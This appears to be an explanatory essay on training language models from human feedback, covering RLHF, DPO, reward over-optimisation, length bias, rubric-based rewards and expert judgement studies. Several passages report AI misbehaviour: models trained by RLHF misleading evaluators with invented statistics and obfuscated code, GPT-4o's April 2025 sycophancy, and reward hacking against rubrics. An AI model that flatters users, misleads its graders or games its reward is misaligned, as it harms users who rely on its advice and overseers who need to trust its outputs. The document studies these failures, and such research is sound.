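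Contractors comparing answers from the largest InstructGPT model and the original GPT-3, which have the same number of weights, preferred InstructGPT's 85% of the time. They also preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's weights to GPT-3's own. The comparisons cannot have taught such a small model more facts than GPT-3 had learned. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests that what RLHF adds is best understood as style. In its example, the untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 is asked to continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produces George W. Bush's name, then continues with the governor of Florida and a list of dated events. A chatbot trained with RLHF gives the name in a sentence and stops.

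### Training without a separate reward model

PPO requires keeping several large models in memory and adjusting many settings. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a simpler method, DPO, which trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons. The derivation has four steps, and every probability in them is for one fixed prompt.

1. For any reward *r* and penalty strength *β*, there is a formula for the chatbot that earns the highest total reward: *π*(answer) = *π*₀(answer) × exp(*r* / *β*) / *Z*. The number *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer.
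2. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the chatbot: *r* = *β* log [*π*(answer) / *π*₀(answer)] + *β* log *Z*.
3. The Bradley–Terry formula only needs the gap between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they share the same *Z*, and it cancels:
   *r*ᴀ − *r*ʙ = *β* log [*π*(A) / *π*₀(A)] − *β* log [*π*(B) / *π*₀(B)]
4. Putting this gap into the usual loss gives a quantity that depends only on the chatbot's own probabilities, which are easy to compute.

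At the start of training, *π* and *π*₀ are equal, the gap is 0, and the predicted preference is 50%. Suppose that after some steps the chatbot is four times as likely as before to write answer A and half as likely to write answer B. The difference between the logarithms is log 8, or 2.08. With *β* at 0.1, the gap is 0.21, the predicted preference for A is 55%, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.59. To reach a prediction of 75%, the odds of A over B would have to grow by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049. This requires only a small change per word, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words. In an answer of 200 words, raising each word's probability by about 6% is enough.

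In the original experiments, DPO did as well as RLHF with PPO, or better, with almost no tuning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes DPO as much simpler to implement and more stable in training. DPO keeps the penalty, since the starting model is still in the formula. But in its basic form it trains on a fixed set of answers and generates no new ones. Its inventors also noticed a slight fall in performance late in one training run, and asked whether this was over-optimisation, a problem already known from reward models.

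### When a higher score means a worse answer

A reward model's scores are reliable only for outputs like those that raters compared. As the chatbot changes, it produces new kinds of output, some of which will mistakenly score well. Training then makes those outputs more frequent. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which raising the reward model's score lowers the true reward.

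When Christiano and colleagues trained a program to play Pong and collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies that repeated the same movements. The early clips had taught the reward model only part of what makes good play. Collecting new comparisons throughout training gave better results, because raters could mark down the strange behaviour as it appeared.

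Stiennon and colleagues measured the effect by training a series of summarisers with weaker and weaker penalties and asking raters to compare their summaries with the reference summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, the reward model predicted further improvement, but raters liked the summaries less, and eventually summaries with higher scores tended to be less liked. When the summarisers were optimised for ROUGE, an automatic measure that counts overlapping words, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level than with the reward model.

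Testing many levels of optimisation on people is expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. A second reward model learned from its choices, and the researchers could track the gold score as they trained against the second model. The results followed a curve:

gold score = *d* × (*a* − *b* log *d*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the reward model's size and data. With *a* at 2 and *b* at 1, the score peaks at about 2.7, when *d* is also 2.7, and falls back to zero when *d* reaches 7.4. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. Dropping the reward model therefore does not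 prevent over-optimisation, and this confirms the suspicion that DPO's inventors had raised.

A strong enough penalty stops training before the decline, but the developer needs an independent measure of quality to find where it peaks. A more accurate reward model also helps, but accuracy rises slowly. In the summary experiments, doubling the number of comparisons raised it by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. At that rate, an extra five points from data alone would take more than 20 times as many comparisons.

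Training on preferences can also damage abilities that raters weren't asked to judge. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these losses by mixing some next-word prediction into the training, and contractors liked the resulting model's answers just as much as the earlier version's.

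### What raters can check

A reward model that predicted raters' choices perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes. Raters normally see the prompt and the answers, but not the person who wrote the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to infer what the user wanted and to skip prompts that were too unclear, and acknowledged that the contractors might guess wrong. They also stopped asking whether an answer was potentially harmful, because the contractors had to speculate about how somebody would use it. Raters can check a summary against the original post in about a minute, but they may not have time to check a legal argument or a long program. When they don't, an incorrect answer that looks right earns the same reward as a correct one.

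In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters. In their reading task, evaluators saw a question about a story, two possible answers, and a model's choice with its argument. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, though the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which most people need about 15 minutes to read. In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could run it on their own tests. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and ten students who knew Python, and paid them more for correct decisions.

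The reading models were trained against two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of arguments about these stories, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. For programming, the reward depended only on whether the code passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had also relied on a few easy tests.

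| Task and reward | Change in how often evaluators approved | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of these stories | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

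The models' answers barely became more correct. The paper's headline increases, 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, come from the last column, which covers only items that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. These figures are in percentage points; in relative terms, evaluators accepted wrong answers about 60% more often in both tasks. Even before RLHF, the reading evaluators did little better than random guessing.

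After RLHF, the reading model supported its wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote tangled code, so evaluators gave up following the logic and relied on their own tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's clearer program failed the evaluator's first test, though it passed 58.3% of the full set.

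Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that this was ordinary RLHF. They found that the code had cut the stories to fewer than 500 tokens before giving them to the model. They estimate that this made between 86% and 88% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward models never received the story, so they could only reward arguments for sounding good. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the original code, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. They then used a newer model, gave it and the reward model the full story, and had the model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the full stories again, accuracy stayed near chance.

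The critics reran only the reading task with general preferences and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They also found that about a third of the problems in the programming task were truncated, but said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there. In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team argue that truncation is common in popular training software. They say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long document.

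That reply describes a real situation, but the original paper presented its training as standard practice and did not mention these restrictions. The reading results are best taken as evidence of what happens when neither the model nor the grader has the facts, so training can reward only persuasion. They are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a well-run project. The programming result is better supported, although nobody has yet reported an independent replication with people.

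Wen and colleagues also tried two remedies. When they rewarded actual correctness instead of predicted human approval, the model's answers improved and its mistakes misled evaluators far less often. This only works where someone can establish the correct answer. The other remedy was a detector for signs of deception in the model's internal activity. A similar detector had scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%, at catching a model that researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code. On the RLHF models, the detector was hardly better than guessing.

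### The pull towards length

Longer summaries tend to cover more of a post, so raters often prefer them, and a reward model can learn to score summaries higher just for being longer. Stiennon and colleagues tried to limit this by using only posts whose original summaries were between 24 and 48 tokens long, but their models still learned to write longer summaries. After they corrected for length, the rate at which people preferred the largest model's summaries to the reference summaries fell by about five percentage points, to roughly 65%. Length also explained about a third of that model's advantage over one trained by imitation.

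Raters had a mild and partly justified preference for longer summaries, and the reward model trained on their judgements learned a stronger one. The researchers asked people to improve summaries with very small edits, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited versions higher. Overall it did so 82.8% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred the edited versions 84.1% of the time. When the edit shortened the summary, people still preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

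The 2024 work on DPO-type methods tested a correction that lowers an answer's score according to its length. The correction changed the balance between quality and distance from the starting model, but did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models held closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length, so a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model does not cure this bias either.

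### Flattery and the thumbs-up button

Paid raters mostly judge answers to other people's questions. A rater who reads a chatbot's praise for a stranger's business plan gets no pleasure from it and may notice that the plan is bad. The user who wrote the plan may enjoy the praise and overlook the flaws, and it is the user who presses the thumbs-up button. Chandna and colleagues make the same distinction. They doubt that the reading experiment shows much about training on paid raters' judgements, but accept that training on users' feedback has already caused trouble in a real product.

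On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had decided this was unacceptable. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, which it says removed much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

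OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company trained its models. A model first learned to imitate good answers written by people or by existing models. OpenAI then trained it by reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once, which measured whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users liked them. Human preference was therefore one of several signals by 2025, whereas in InstructGPT the whole reward came from a single reward model trained on it. OpenAI also looked at human preference when it tried out new versions on a small share of users, using their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and their choices between answers.

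The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery. For example, suppose a flattering answer scores 0.4 lower than a frank one on the main reward but 1.0 higher on the thumbs reward. If the thumbs reward has a fifth of the main reward's weight, the frank answer scores 0.2 higher overall. If it has half the weight, the flattering answer scores 0.1 higher, and training will steadily make flattery more common even though nobody intended it.

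OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured flattery. Users who tried the new version liked it, but this was weak evidence because the model had been trained on much the same kind of approval. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, and the company released it anyway. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Such feedback can show whether users found an answer pleasant, but they may need months to find out whether it was good advice.

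OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery, let poor behaviour block a release even when the numbers look good, give more weight to expert testers, and invite some users to try new versions early. It gave no measurements of how well these steps worked. It also did not promise to stop using thumbs data, which it said was often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, who helped create InstructGPT and has since left OpenAI, was more doubtful. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* reproduces remarks in which he called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, since nobody yet understands all the ways it can go wrong.

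## Expert judgement: stated criteria and what experts cannot put into words

A thumbs-up records whether a user liked an answer, but most users can't tell whether a contract clause would hold up in court. For judgements like that, developers hire lawyers, doctors and mathematicians, whose time costs far more than an ordinary rater's. An expert can mark the first wrong step in a solution, write criteria for a good answer, or pick the better of two finished answers. These methods differ in how much the expert has to put into words. An expert who marks a step has to supply a correction, and one who writes criteria has to state in advance everything that matters, while one who compares answers doesn't have to explain the choice.

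### Marking the first wrong step

Suppose a shop cuts the price of an 80-euro coat by 25% and later raises the new price by 25%. A model has to find the final price, and writes:

1. 25% of 80 is 20.
2. The reduced price is 80 − 20 = 60.
3. Raising it by 25% adds 20, which gives 80.
4. The final price is 80 euros.

A mathematician marks line 3 as the first error and writes the correct step, that 25% of 60 is 15, so the price rises to 75. The mathematician stops there because line 4, though also false, follows correctly from line 3, and marking it as a mistake would penalise sound reasoning. If training rewarded only a correct final answer, the model would receive no reward, and all four lines would become less probable, including the two correct ones.

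circe's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* describes how a friend did this work for Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI, while he was a student. He set questions that had a single final answer. The model was given the answer and tried to write a correct solution that reached it. The friend marked the first wrong line and wrote the right step, and the model continued from his correction. A sound solution typically took up to three or four corrections. If the model solved a question quickly, he earned nothing for it. This is a second-hand account of one worker's experience, but it shows how a developer can concentrate an expert's effort on the places where a model fails.

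Developers can use such marks to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists a version that scores a whole solution by multiplying these probabilities. Four steps with a probability of 0.95 each give a score of 0.81. If the third step's probability is 0.1 instead, the score falls to 0.09.

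Shan and Shao note that scoring work step by step assumes it divides into meaningful steps. A proof usually does, but a letter to an anxious client may have the wrong tone throughout even if no particular line is wrong.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

For work of that kind, an expert can write a rubric. A language-model grader, which is a language model that scores outputs in place of a person, then applies it to each draft. In its simplest form, the reward is a weighted sum:

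reward = Σ (weight of the criterion) × (grader's score for the criterion)

Suppose a woman tells a medical chatbot that she has had a fever, a severe headache and a stiff neck since the morning. A doctor writes four criteria for a good reply and assigns points to each. The grader reads her message and a draft reply, then decides whether the draft meets each criterion.

| Criterion | Points | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
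|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to get emergency care now | +5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explains that the symptoms could mean meningitis | +3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lists other warning signs, such as a rash or confusion | +2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| States a diagnosis as certain | −4 | No | Yes | No |
| Total | | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Reward | | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The last row follows the method of HealthBench, a test of medical answers with its own rubrics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that HealthBench adds up the points for every criterion that applies, including penalties, and divides by the positive points available, here 10. Draft A scores above the average reward of about 0.63 and drafts B and C score below it, so training makes replies like A more likely and replies like B and C less likely.

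Following Draft C would leave a woman with possible meningitis at home, yet the draft gets half of the available reward. In a weighted sum, small merits can offset a fatal omission unless the doctor chose the points to prevent this. Choosing the points therefore also takes expert judgement, and is probably harder than choosing the criteria, because doctors rarely have to decide how many warning signs are worth one referral.

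The result also depends on how penalties are treated. For its analysis, the reward-hacking paper turned each penalty into a credit for avoiding the fault. Draft A would then earn 12 of 14 points, or 0.86. A reply of only "Hello" would earn 4 of 14, or 0.29, because it states no diagnosis. HealthBench's own method would give that reply zero.

Reward hacking means raising the score without doing the task better. The paper found the same patterns of reward hacking on HealthBench as with its own rubrics, but they were weaker on HealthBench, and the difference in criteria may help explain this. About 90% of the criteria in the paper's own rubrics reward including something and 9% reward avoiding a fault, compared with 76% and 23% on HealthBench. A model that earns points almost entirely for including things presumably learns to include more of them, whether or not the reader needs them.

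Shan and Shao describe another trade-off in how the grader answers. Yes-or-no verdicts are easy to add up but coarse. Written critiques carry more information but are hard to turn into a number, and scales that describe each level of quality fall in between.

A rubric is attractive because the doctor writes it once and the grader can apply it to any number of drafts. But it works only to the extent that the doctor can state what makes a reply good, and an earlier generation of engineers found that experts often struggle to do so.

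### The trouble with asking experts for rules

In the 1980s, many companies built expert systems, programs that reached decisions by following if–then rules taken from specialists. One of the best known, XCON, checked and completed orders for Digital Equipment Corporation's computers and eventually had thousands of rules. Programmers got these rules by interviewing specialists at length. The specialists often recited textbook rules that they didn't follow themselves, and left out exceptions that had never seemed worth mentioning. They could see that an answer was wrong without being able to name the missing rule. The field called this difficulty the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued in *Mind over Machine* (1986) that experts mostly recognise situations instead of applying rules, so an interviewer who insists on rules will get the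 ones that beginners use.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, summed up the general point in 1966 as "we can know more than we can tell", and called such knowledge tacit. The sociologist Harry Collins later divided it by origin. Some tacit knowledge belongs to the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle, and some belongs to a group, such as which jokes are acceptable at a funeral. People acquire the second kind by taking part in the group's life. Spangher and colleagues cite an example from food safety, in which inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time. Reviewing one another's work, rather than adding rules, reduced the disagreement.

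However, a skill may look tacit only because nobody has found the right words for it. Hatcheries want to separate male from female chicks within a day of hatching, when they look almost identical. Professional sexers examine the opening under the tail and can sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98% accuracy, and people in the trade believed this took years of practice. In a 1987 study, the psychologists Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar asked complete beginners to sort 18 photographs, including some rare and difficult cases. The beginners did only slightly better than guessing. The researchers then told them where to find one small structure and explained that it bulges in males but is flat or hollow in females. After this brief instruction, the beginners did about as well on the same photographs as a group of professional sexers.

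The instruction taught the beginners the visual part of chick sexing, or a large part of it, but not the handling or the speed. They could take their time over a still picture, whereas a professional has to pick up a live chick, expose the right spot with the fingers and decide in less than a second. Collins has a separate category for knowledge that people could state but for some reason have not, and the visual cue seems to belong there.

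An expert's inability to explain a judgement is weak evidence that nobody could explain it. To find out how much a particular rubric misses, researchers need to compare its scores with the judgements the same experts make when they don't have to explain themselves.

### Lawyers with and without a rubric

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for legal work in *JudgmentBench*, using 30 tasks from a private collection owned by Harvey, a legal software company. In one task, the model had to revise an indemnity clause in the client's favour, and in another, draft questions for a first interview with a defendant. Legal experts had already written a rubric of two to 26 criteria for each task. Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, judged the answers. They alternated between the two methods from task to task, so no lawyer used both on the same task.

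Such a test needs answers whose order of quality is known in advance, without relying on either method. Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write the answers at three levels. Their prompt set six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and completeness, all to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". The model produced 50 versions at each level for each task. The lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 comparisons.

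| Measure | Rubric scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Single judgements that match the intended order (ties count as half) | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Tasks where "excellent" came out above "intermediate" | 17 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Median time per judgement | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

For each task, the researchers pooled all the lawyers' judgements, averaging the rubric scores and applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the comparisons. They then calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 when a method puts the three levels in the intended order, 0.5 when it swaps two neighbouring levels, and −1 when it reverses the order.

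Pooling explains why the two correlations are so far apart even though single judgements differ by only 13 percentage points. Each pair of levels in a task received about 17 comparisons. If each comparison independently has a 67% chance of being right, the majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. Pooling helps rubric scores much less. As more lawyers are added, the average score approaches what the rubric rewards, so adding lawyers won't separate good work from excellent work if the rubric doesn't.

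These rubrics hardly distinguished better answers from worse ones. When Yang and colleagues looked at individual criteria, about three quarters of the comparisons between answers of different levels were ties. An "excellent" answer earned more points than an "intermediate" one in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%. The criteria were mostly relevant, since 67 of the 84 that the researchers checked concerned one of the six qualities, usually completeness. But an intermediate answer can mention every required point, so a criterion that only checks for a mention will not distinguish it from a better answer.

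Penalties also caused problems when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics in place of the lawyers. From the lowest level to the highest, average positive points rose from 9.4 to 9.9 to 10.3, but deductions rose from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0. As a result, "excellent" answers averaged 7.3, below the 7.5 for "intermediate" ones. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4's scores put "excellent" above "intermediate" in 83% of tasks instead of 37%. With the lawyers' own scores, leaving out the deductions made little difference.

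### What the lawyers may have been responding to

The comparison results look so good partly because of how the researchers built the quality levels. A model told to be more thorough writes more, and the "excellent" answers were typically about twice as long as the "intermediate" ones. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of the comparisons.

Yang and colleagues tested this by asking 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their pairs again. The "excellent" answers were unchanged, but the model had rewritten the weaker ones to be longer. The lawyers had originally preferred the "excellent" answer in 70.3% of these pairs, but they preferred it in only 43.7% once the weaker one was longer.

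To separate length from everything else, the researchers assumed that being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. If *Q* is the advantage from other differences and *L* is the advantage from length, then

50 + *Q* + *L* = 70.3

50 + *Q* − *L* = 43.7

Subtracting one equation from the other gives an *L* of 13.3 points and a *Q* of 7.0, so about two thirds of the original advantage was associated with length. At equal length, lawyers would prefer the "excellent" answer about 57% of the time, not far above the rubrics' 54.2%. The two figures come from different sets of pairs, and the follow-up repeated only the comparisons, so they show at most that the true gap between the methods may be much smaller than the headline result.

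As with the Reddit summaries, the preference for length may have been partly justified, because rewriting a weak answer at greater length may have improved it. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the preference came from a sound judgement of thoroughness or from a habit of choosing the longer answer.

A broader limit is that the intended order depends on one model's interpretation of "excellent". A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience reviewed the answers and found the differences realistic, but all six qualities rose and fell together, whereas a real memo may be precise but shallow, or thorough but muddled. Some language models recovered the order better than the lawyers did. In comparisons, Claude Opus 4.8 matched it 89.0% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 82.0%, but GPT-5.4 only 59.9%. The higher-scoring models may be better judges of legal work than practising lawyers,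 or better at detecting what the prompt had changed.

The results by experience are also evidence against reading the study as a measurement of tacit knowledge. If comparisons did better because they let lawyers use knowledge they couldn't state, the most experienced lawyers should have gained the most from them. Those with 20 years or more gained the least, though there were only seven of them. Their comparisons matched the intended order 55.7% of the time and their rubric scores 50.6%, while for lawyers with four to seven years the figures were 74.3% and 55.5%. Yang and colleagues think the pattern fits a simpler explanation, that both novices and experts find it easier to choose between two things than to score one.

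### What rubrics do well

JudgmentBench tested ways of judging answers and did not train a model on either signal. Where researchers have trained on rubrics, the results are more favourable. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on medical and scientific questions, with a rubric for each question. The best version scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science, than models whose grader gave each answer an overall mark on a scale. Rubrics also brought smaller graders closer to the intended judgements and reduced the differences between graders of different sizes, presumably because checking for one named thing is easier than weighing a whole answer.

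Gunjal and colleagues worked at Scale AI, which sells training data. HealthBench uses rubrics, which gives a model trained on rubrics some advantage, so the smaller gain on the multiple-choice test is more independent evidence. Their result doesn't contradict JudgmentBench, because they compared rubrics with overall marks, not with choices between two answers.

Rubrics can help even where a correct answer exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a study that used them to penalise faulty steps in mathematical solutions that still reached the right answer. In another study it describes, combining checkable rewards for closed questions with rubric rewards for open ones worked better than using either type alone.

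An expert doesn't have to write the criteria, either. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, extracted them from people's choices, in four steps:

1. A language model reads two answers, sees which one the rater preferred, and proposes criteria that would explain the choice.
2. A grader applies those criteria to the same pair. If it picks the wrong answer, the model revises the criteria and tries again, up to ten times.
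3. A program compares the criteria from many pairs and keeps a set that overlaps as little as possible.
4. The model arranges that set under five headings.

The process had produced about 60 criteria after 70 pairs, and further pairs added little that was new. On RewardBench2, a standard test of whether a grader prefers the better answer, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 74.37% without these criteria and 80.91% with them. A reward model of the same size, trained on 26 million pairs, scored 78.20%.

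Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that a small number of principles underlie people's preferences. But Qwen3-8B had already learned much about good answers before it was given any criteria, so the 70 pairs were not a substitute for 26 million. With criteria from an existing hand-written prompt, it scored 78.93%, and the best trained reward model in the comparison scored 86.50%. The method also runs the grader several times on each pair to collect votes, which takes more computation than running a reward model once.

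The grader's clearest advantage was in handling length. The researchers used it to label pairs of answers, trained a chatbot on the labels, and measured how often the chatbot beat a reference model. Its win rate was 54.2%, and rose to 57.0% after a correction for style. A chatbot trained with the conventional reward model started slightly higher, at 55.1%, but fell to 50.3% after the correction, which suggests that it had won partly because its answers were long-winded. Developers can read a rubric and add "concise" to it, but a bias towards length is much harder to find and correct among the billions of weights of a reward model.

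The criteria in this experiment describe good answers in ordinary conversation, and Xie and colleagues warn that the criteria may miss what matters in specialised fields. But their software searches for criteria until it stops finding useful ones, and the same method can be used to examine how far any set of human choices can be put into words.

### Measuring what the criteria miss

Spangher and colleagues, whose dataset of found judgements came up earlier, did this on a large scale. They gathered 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts and turned them into 42 prediction tasks in seven fields, such as which papers win prizes, which code changes a project accepts and which stories readers vote for. For each task they built three models:

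- The first used only the results of programs that check something definite, such as whether a code change passes its tests.
- The second also used stated criteria, which a language-model grader applied to each text. For stories, these included whether the prose stumbles when read aloud and whether small tensions keep the reader turning pages.
- The third trained directly on the texts and the judgements, with the criteria scores as additional input.

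The articulability gap is how much better the third model predicts the judgements than the second does. The study scores each model by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

One of the tasks uses 96,080 stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to a prompt. Half of the stories had a score of at least 10. The model with stated criteria reached 0.665, and the model trained on the votes reached 0.792, a gap of 0.127. To express the first result as a share of the second, both have to be measured from the level of guessing:

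articulable share = (0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.165 / 0.292 ≈ 57%

By this measure, stated criteria account for a little over half of what a model can learn from the votes. In the study, this share is 85% or more overall for code, mathematics, journalism and law, although it is lower for some individual tasks. For creative writing, humour and peer review, it ranges from 61% to 85%. Surprisingly, stated criteria, such as whether a joke misdirects the listener before its reveal, account for about 85% of what is predictable about votes on jokes.

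The shares depend on the third model having learned about quality, but a large model will use any clue that predicts the votes. In the raw Reddit data, many low-scoring posts were moderators' removal notices, so a model could predict a low score by recognising the notice. High-scoring stories were also 30% longer on average. Spangher and colleagues deleted the notices and balanced the lengths before training. They could not remove every clue; for example, writers add a note more often when they edit a successful story. The data also don't identify writers, so the researchers could not check whether the model had learned to recognise popular ones.

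They also searched for other misleading clues and corrected the model's scores for them. After 70 corrections, the result for story votes had fallen by 0.05 from 0.79 and appeared to be levelling off at about 0.73. If the criteria-based model stays at 0.665, the articulable share becomes 0.165 / 0.23, or about 72%, and the gap shrinks by nearly half. If the same corrections also lowered the criteria-based model's result, the share would be smaller. For this task, the part that the criteria miss could be from about a quarter to more than two fifths, depending on how strictly one defines a misleading clue.

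A shortage of criteria did not cause the gap that remained after every correction. Increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the second model's result from 0.607 to 0.665, and the researchers estimate that an unlimited search for criteria would reach about 0.668. Better graders and better ways of combining the criteria also failed to close the gap.

### Whether the gap is tacit knowledge

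Spangher and colleagues do not call the gap tacit knowledge. They identified it by ruling out other explanations, and they say they have not shown that it is tacit knowledge as a person holds it. They also list as a limitation that software found the criteria, some of them in a large collection of written advice, and that no expert in any of the fields wrote a rubric for the study. Someone who understood what makes a Reddit story work might name a criterion the software missed, comparable to the small bulge in the chick example.

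Part of the gap may also come from information the grader lacks, rather than from criteria that are hard to put into words. Two people read texts that the third model rated much higher than the second did, and tried to describe what the texts had in common. They mentioned clear writing, a twist and, less often, novelty. Novelty is easy to add to a rubric, but a grader that reads one story cannot tell whether a hundred others on the forum have used the same idea. Training on the whole forum gives a model some basis for judging this.

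Across tasks, selections by editors and prize juries were the easiest to capture in stated criteria and the votes of large groups were the hardest, which is unexpected if tacit knowledge belongs mainly to experts. In academic publishing, the articulable share was 64% for prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. In fiction, experts' best-of lists showed no gap. Gaps tended to be larger where more people took part in each decision, with a correlation of 0.46. This fits Collins's idea of knowledge that a group holds collectively. Another possible explanation is that juries prefer qualities they can name because they have to defend their choices to one another.

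The gap, whatever it consists of, affects which texts a system would learn to produce. When the second and third models picked different stories as the best for a prompt, the story readers voted for most was the third model's pick 1.5 times as often as the second's. For citations of academic papers, the ratio was 4.4 to 1.

The two models also ranked stories written by language models differently. For a prompt about a necromancer, the model with stated criteria gave first place to a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it in dialogue. This story had top marks for rising tension and payoff and none for voice. The model trained on votes gave first place to a quiet first-person account with no dialogue, which had top marks for voice and none for rising tension or payoff. Each model ranked the other's top story about tenth out of 22. A writing system trained with the stated criteria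 as its reward would presumably drift towards the first kind of story, but Spangher and colleagues left that experiment for future work.

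## When raters are inconsistent or disagree

A story's score on Reddit combines the votes of people who wanted different things from it, and probably of some who barely read it. Most collections of human judgements are similarly mixed. The contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT agreed on about 73% of comparisons, but we can't tell from that figure whether the disagreements came from tired raters, confused ones or people with different opinions. A developer should discard a tired rater's answer, but discarding a minority opinion removes accurate information about what the raters think.

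In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) reviewed 95 papers on steering language models with human feedback. They found that the field often treats people's preferences as stable, objective and shared by everyone. Most of the studies that asked raters to compare outputs gave them no way to say that neither was good.

### Five reasons for a different answer

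The simplest reason raters are inconsistent or disagree is carelessness. A rater who skims two answers at the end of a long shift may pick the worse one, but would correct the choice on a second look.

A non-attitude is an answer given by someone who has no opinion on the question. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when the same people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues were only weakly related. Many seemed to have had no opinion either time and to have answered out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Raters are in a similar position when they have to score a chatbot's "Hi there!" from 1 to 100, since few people have an opinion about how good a greeting is.

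A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. People react differently when told that an operation has a 90% survival rate than when told that the same operation has a 10% death rate. They also sometimes choose one option over another and then give the rejected option the higher score. Such answers still contain some information. A rater who picks answer A in three settings out of four has a weak preference for A, which a developer can reasonably train on.

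Raters may also interpret the rating question differently. Suppose a user writes that her dog has died and asks what to do with its leftover medicine. One answer explains how to dispose of it, and another offers sympathy and suggests asking the vet. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative will choose the first, and one who takes it to mean supportive will choose the second. Psychologists who design tests say a question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in every group that answers it. The question of which answer is more helpful lacks it here, so the average of the two raters' scores measures neither quality.

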